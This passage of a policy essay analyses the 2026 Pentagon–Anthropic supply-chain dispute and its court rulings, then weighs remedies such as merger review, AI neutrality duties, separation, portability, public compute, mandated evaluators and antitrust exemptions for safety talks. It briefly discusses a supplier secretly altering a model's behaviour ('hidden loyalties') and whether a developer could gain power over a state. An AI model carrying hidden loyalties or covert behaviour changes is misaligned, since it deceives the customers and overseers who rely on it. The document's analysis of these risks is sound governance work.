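On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

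Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| Question | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
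|---|---|---|
| Which law did the case concern? | A procurement law with a narrower definition of supply-chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes, because it could change how Claude works, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes, in breach of the First Amendment | No, it excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
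| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, and the later chance to respond made any error harmless |
| What happened to the government's measures? | The court set aside the designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stayed in place |

The two rulings differ partly because they concern different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the judges also disagreed about the government's motives. The California court pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the restrictions were in force, and that it kept negotiating a contract after calling the company a risk.

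The appeals court split two to one, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it refused authorised military work, as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic could not switch off a model the Pentagon was already using, but it trained each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one for ever. In Grossman and Hart's terms, a contract for the current version leaves residual control rights with the company that trains the next one.

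Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit, not at a supplier that openly enforced its terms, and she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

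### Who had power over whom

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the armed forces fight, and there is a serious argument behind the accusation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. If no other company could supply a comparable model, Anthropic's terms would give an unelected company something like a veto over military policy.

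But the Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The California court also found that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. Refusing to sell a product for two particular uses is a much weaker kind of power than forcing someone to act against their will. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that a developer can already override a state.

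Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon gives much more support to the idea that a state can hold up a developer. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting and built special versions of Claude for national security work. These investments were specific to one customer, the Pentagon, which then demanded new terms. The publisher in Klein and colleagues' example could cut what it paid the printer, but it couldn't stop other publishers from using the press.

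Losing the $200 million contract alone would have cost Anthropic little. Spread evenly over two years, the contract would have made up about 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the cost of its designation at billions of dollars in lost business.

Hegseth's ban on contractors could have damaged Anthropic far more than it did. Read literally, it would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because all three are defence contractors that also supply Anthropic with compute and resell its models. A developer that owned its data centres and sold directly to customers would have been harder to hurt this way. That protects the public when a government is punishing a critic, but it also harms the public by making a reasonable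 safety law harder to enforce.

Competition among developers protects customers from any one of them, but it also lets a government replace a developer that refuses to do something dangerous. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, at least under its contract, but it could not prevent the use of another developer's AI in them.

The Pentagon's stated fear is that a supplier might secretly change a model's behaviour, which would resemble the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. That fear is reasonable in general, but the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. A supplier that accepts every contract term could make secret changes just as easily.

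Later in 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. It may have had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans. The government was thus able to interrupt the work of customers around the world, including any foreign governments that depended on the models.

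Regulators and courts can take much longer. Anthropic waited more than five months for the California judgment. During that time, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". An executive that can act within hours therefore has an advantage over any company that needs a court to stop it.

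### The sceptical case

Many of these dangers depend on AI replacing people quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that it will. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly. They see institutions as an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would make exclusive access hard to keep.

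Kapoor and colleagues are also cautious about AI that improves itself. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had written. They see a growing gap between open-ended research and tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has advanced rapidly. METR, however, is concerned about automated research at Anthropic. The disagreement matters because if a developer still needs hundreds of researchers, those researchers can object to what it does.

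This view comes from an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that it will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The Pentagon dispute fits that prediction poorly, because it shows that an institution can adopt AI quickly and then be slow to remove it. By the time the dispute became public, a contractor had already used Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

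Competition between integrated companies is another reason for doubt. If Google, OpenAI and SpaceX each owned most of what they needed, none could easily cut off the others, and each would have reason to expose a rival's attempt to seize power. But this check works only if the rivals are similarly strong and can find out what the others are doing, which integration makes harder. Rivals may also all accept the same government demand, as Hegseth said other suppliers would.

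No developer owns everything it needs, either. All of them rely on chip factories they don't control, and most rely on public power grids. A government could stop deliveries of new chips, but this would limit a developer's growth long before it put the installed chips out of use. Some data centres will have their own gas-fired generators, which makes the grid a weaker restraint, but the generators still need fuel.

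Developers also depend on courts and police to enforce their ownership of data centres, so a developer that openly defied a working government would probably lose its buildings before it gained any political power. A developer allied with the head of state is a more serious danger, because the government could use its control of permits and chip exports to help the company instead of restraining it.

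Judges and people outside the company would then have to provide more of the restraint. In the Pentagon dispute, Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Those employees worked for competitors, so neither Anthropic nor its largest customer in the dispute could fire them for taking part.

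## Which rules could keep outside checks alive, and at what cost?

To protect the kind of independence that let OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic in court, governments can stop a developer from buying an outsider, make it treat outsiders fairly, or create new outsiders with public money. Each option has drawbacks, and some would bring back the bargaining problems that ownership had solved.

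### Merger review

Competition authorities can block a purchase that would harm competition, but only if the deal counts as a merger. In the European Union, it counts if one company gains lasting control of another. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used a lower threshold, "material influence", in the cases below. Most of the large AI partnerships still did not count as mergers.

| Deal | Authority | Decision | Main reason |
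|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | Not a merger | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | No review | Microsoft had had influence since 2019 and had not moved up to control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | No review | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | No review | Google had not gained material influence |
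| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | Reviewed and cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |

The CMA took 15 months to decide that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The FTC studied such partnerships in a 2025 staff report, but American authorities don't appear to have challenged any of them in court. Private lawsuits haven't done much better. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft for requiring OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, and in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

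American law makes companies notify the authorities before they buy more than about $130 million of another company's voting shares. Minority stakes often avoid this requirement because they are structured as non-voting shares, which generally don't count. The authorities can still challenge such a stake in court if they hear of it and can prove harm.

In a licence-and-hire deal, one company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its leaders instead of buying the start-up. Microsoft did this with the chatbot maker Inflection in 2024, and Google did it with Windsurf a year later. The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger anyway. The European Commission had to drop its own inquiry after the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't refer a deal to it unless they have the power to review that deal themselves. The countries that had asked the Commission to step in lacked that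 power.

Merger reviews triggered by a company's sales will miss a small firm like Promptfoo, which matters because of whom it tests. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires designated "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet and Microsoft, to tell the Commission about any acquisition of a digital business, whatever its size. But this rule only requires them to inform the Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the first list of gatekeepers in 2023.

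SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor was far above any size threshold for merger review, but it closed 59 days after SpaceX exercised its option. In-depth American investigations usually take many months, so the authorities apparently let the deal through after a first look, and none seems to have attached conditions. They would have had little reason to object on the basis of a concentration index. Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the coding-tool market and together held more than 70 per cent, according to figures Brookings cites. If Cursor had 24 per cent and SpaceX's own tools had 2, the merger would have raised the index by 96 points, just under the 100-point threshold for presuming harm. SpaceX and Cursor had also already released a model together under their contract, so a late objection would have prevented less.

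Merger review also doesn't cover anything a developer builds for itself, such as Claude Code or the Colossus data centres. Regulators check whether customers will pay more or get worse products, which reveals little about whether outsiders can still see what a developer does. A government could require them to check that too. British ministers can already intervene in a newspaper merger to preserve a range of owners, and a similar power could protect independent testers of AI models. But ministers could also use it against a company they disliked, as the Pentagon dispute suggests.

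The industry's main objection is that stricter review discourages investment in start-ups. *Antitrust at a Crossroads* (2025), from the technology trade association ACT, argues that uncertainty about acquisitions "narrows exit paths" for founders. Suppose an investor puts 10 into a start-up that has a 10 per cent chance of selling for 120 and is otherwise worthless. The average return is 12, so the investor goes ahead. If authorities blocked a quarter of such sales, and a blocked start-up were worth 40 on its own, the average return would fall to 10 and the investor would only break even.

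Blocking a purchase would bring back hold-up only where contracts work badly. Hold-up looks like a small problem for programming tools, because their licences let a buyer keep using them. It could be a larger problem for joint training, where the two sides would have to agree in advance on who may use which data.

### Equal access

A government can also let a developer own applications but require it to treat competing ones fairly. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) compares this with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some websites over others, and includes a draft law for Congress. Its rule would forbid developers that sell access to their models from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. *To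 unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues for much the same ban. Tom Wheeler led the American communications regulator when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. Later regulators repealed those rules and restored them, and a court struck them down in January 2025. This history is a good argument for a law instead of an agency rule.

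Existing American antitrust law probably won't preserve outside checks. Brookings argues that even a monopolist may refuse to deal with its competitors, citing a Supreme Court decision that is presumably *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). In that case, the court worried that forced sharing would weaken the incentive to invest and turn judges into central planners. An older case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), left some room for claims against a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival, which is closer to what happened to Windsurf. But a customer would first have to prove that the developer had monopoly power. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40 per cent of business spending on models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent, and courts rarely find a monopoly at 40 per cent. Brookings therefore thinks a new law is necessary but doesn't expect one soon.

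Besanson's proposal is the most detailed. It adds a fourth duty, about restricted models, to the three in Besanson and Celani's companion paper on the law.

| Duty | What the developer would have to do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal service | Give competing applications about the same speed, reliability and limits as its own, and publish the figures | Benefits its own application gets from joint design |
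| Open routing | Keep records of which tools its assistant could have used, which it chose and any commercial ties | Cases where nobody can say which tool was better |
| Fair terms | Offer similar customers similar terms, and not punish those that also buy from other developers | Refusals based on how a customer differs |
| Open tiers | Publish why it restricts a model, who qualifies for it and when it will release the model more widely | A model it keeps entirely for itself |

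The fair-terms duty might not have protected Windsurf. Anthropic would have argued that a customer about to join OpenAI was not similar to its other customers, and a court might well have agreed.

Besanson would impose the duties only on a developer that meets four conditions. Customers must rely heavily on its model and find it expensive to leave, it must compete with them in several kinds of product, and it must have been caught discriminating. Discrimination here means a measured service gap above 0.1, or a restricted model for which τ × κ exceeds 0.2 without adequate transparency, where τ is the capability gap between the restricted and ordinary models and κ is the share of customers shut out. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions. But the conclusion relies on predicted gaps, and by Besanson's own formula Google's should be at most about 0.08. Google's τ ×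 κ is only 0.03, so on those numbers the duties would not apply to Google.

A rule that limits gaps in service could also make service worse. In the earlier example, a supplier gave its own application a service level of 0.98 and each rival 0.70. Suppose it has six rivals and a rule allows a gap of only 0.1. If the access fee and market shares stay the same, the formulas imply that the supplier would cut its own application to about 0.81 and raise its rivals to only about 0.71, because worsening one application costs much less than improving six. The rivals would gain customers, but most users would get no better service and many would get worse.

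Besanson recommends a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 because a developer that can't favour its own products at all may invest less in computing capacity. The estimate that the four duties would bring benefits of roughly $40–55 billion a year has much weaker support. It assumes each user loses $8 to $25, and Google's share of the total doesn't match its inputs, since 5 billion users losing $12 each would lose $60 billion, not the $45 billion shown. Besanson presents the figures as illustrations, and they shouldn't count as evidence that the duties are worth their cost.

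For application makers, equal access would reduce hold-up, because a developer could no longer attract them with good service and then worsen it. But a duty to supply would leave the developer more exposed by weakening its threats to cut customers off. OpenAI, for example, got better protection against distillation from SpaceX after threatening to stop supplying Cursor. Besanson allows exceptions for preventing abuse, but the developer might have to prove the abuse to a regulator while it continued.

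### When is a safety restriction genuine?

Besanson's fourth duty would require a developer that reserves a strong model for some customers to publish its reasons beforehand, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set out technical conditions for a wider release, with regular reviews. A restriction that met all three requirements would count as lawful unless someone showed otherwise. In Besanson's view, Anthropic's Project Glasswing met them in April 2026.

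These requirements are easy to satisfy on paper. Almost any developer could write a plausible safety reason, and whoever decides which needs are "comparable" decides which competitors get in. A regulator could learn more from what the developer does with its own products. A model that is too dangerous for a competitor's application should also be too dangerous for the developer's, unless the developer can show that its safeguards are better. A genuine safety restriction should be as strict for customers who pose no commercial threat as for those who do, and an outside evaluator should be able to confirm the danger.

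But the duty applies only when a developer treats groups of customers differently, so a developer that kept its best model solely for its own research would owe no explanation. That would be worse for competition than Glasswing and harder for outsiders to see. A good rule would also have to cover internal use, or it would give developers a reason to cancel programmes that offer some outsiders access.

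### Separation, portability and public compute

The most drastic remedy is to forbid one company from owning successive stages. In a March 2026 white paper, listed in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, researchers proposed a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 US law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. They offered it as one of several reforms to consider after a crash in AI investment.

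Separation would remove a developer's reason to favour its own application, and if it covered data centres, another company would again hold the usage records. But it would also bring back, more directly than any other rule, the problems that integration solves. In the earlier example, splitting one company into two that each add a margin would raise the price to users from 6 to 8. Besanson calls separation a "last resort" because it destroys the savings from doing several jobs together. Brookings says banning developers from making applications makes no sense, especially in coding, where they have unusual skills.

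A milder version would let a company own both businesses but require it to run them separately. From 2006 the British telephone company BT ran its network through a division called Openreach, which had to supply BT's competitors with many services through the same systems that BT itself used. The AI equivalent would require Claude Code and Codex to reach their models through the same API as everybody else. Auditors could then compare service much more easily, since there would be only one service to measure. The drawback is that developers might delay or never release features that need closer access to the model.

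Portability rules would make it easier for customers to leave a developer, rather than regulate how it treats those who stay. A developer might have to let customers export their stored conversations, test results and the data they used to adapt a model, in a form that other developers could read. The EU's Data Act already obliges cloud companies to help customers switch, and bans switching charges from January 2027, though it's less clear how far these rules cover access to AI models. No rule can transfer what a customer's engineers have learned about how one model behaves. But portability is the only remedy here that makes customers' investments less specific to one developer, so it addresses the cause of hold-up. Its main drawback is that a developer has less reason to offer customers a low initial price if it expects to lose them, as in the economic model by Xu and colleagues.

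Public compute would add a supplier that doesn't profit from any developer's success. The same white paper suggests turning data centres left idle by a crash into a public cloud. Before any crash, a government would have to pay current prices, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter. A public cloud therefore couldn't realistically replace commercial ones for frontier training, but it could let evaluators and university researchers test openly available models without a developer's permission. The American pilot programme for public AI research has relied partly on computing and credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which weakens its independence. A developer that came to depend on a public cloud would have a supplier that also writes the laws, and Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon illustrates the risk.

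### Evaluators with a legal right to look

METR can see more of Anthropic than almost any other outsider, but only as long as Anthropic allows it. A law could guarantee access without Anthropic's permission. Congress had passed none of the proposals in the table by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

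| Proposal | What it would add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator and evaluations, and in September's version audits of the leading developers by independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | A developer could already be using the model internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended harm that models do to third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

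OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). It also supported a Senate proposal, then in development, that would reportedly let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test models. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on that proposal but said that passing anything soon would be "challenging".

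Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could stop a risky training run, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so such a law would burden it less than competitors that don't, but Anthropic would also lose the power to remove them.

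Legal access would not make evaluators independent by itself. If developers chose and paid them, evaluators who wanted more work would have a reason to be lenient, as critics say of the credit-rating agencies that companies pay to rate their debt. A levy could pay for them instead, and one of 0.1 per cent of revenue would have raised about $16 million from Anthropic in the first half of 2026. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. A similar rule would limit friendships between evaluators and a developer's staff, but it would also remove people who know the systems well. Evaluators would still need a right to publish their findings. The government could let developers remove details that would help competitors, with a regulator deciding which details qualify.

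Giving a regulator the power to stop training also creates a new opportunity for hold-up. A model stays among the best for only a few months, so a regulator that could delay one indefinitely could extract concessions unrelated to safety. A fixed deadline for each decision, with a right of appeal, would limit this. Developers would also have less to fear if the regulator published its reasons.

### Safety talks and competition law

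Rules that apply to everyone are slow to arrive, so developers have tried to cooperate without them. Suppose two developers would each get a payoff of 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 4 and the other would get 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. A binding promise to slow down would give both 3. But Yildirim reports that some legal experts think an industry-wide pause could count as restricting output, and competitors who agree to restrict output can break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

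On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. He asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with the proposals, and Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines, which may share sensitive safety information. The Obama administration had also made clear that companies could share information about cyberattacks.

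The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield the leaders from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". The attorney general, Todd Blanche, declined to prejudge the matter. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a competing AI developer, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

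Some senators were more sympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt some cooperation on security, and senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption appears to have become law.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all such subscribers, and are asking for an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press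 reports and executives' public statements, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't allege the safety concerns are fake, or object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

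A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices led to dangerous work. The court held that this was an argument against competition itself, and so a matter for Congress. The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove an agreement, because executives who say they support a slowdown haven't necessarily promised one another anything. It would also be hard to show how much better the products would otherwise have become. No ruling in the case appears to be public as of early December.

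Integration makes an exemption from competition law riskier than it would be among ordinary competitors. Google and SpaceX rent compute to Anthropic, and OpenAI supplies models for SpaceX's coding tool, so a private meeting about the pace of AI development would also be a meeting of suppliers and customers. A narrow exemption could cover shared tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour, but not prices, capacity or customers. It could also let smaller developers attend, require a government observer and expire after a year or two. But to negotiate a slowdown, companies would have to discuss how much compute each will use and when each will release its next model, which competition law tries to keep out of such meetings. If the government set the pace, the companies would not need to agree on it.
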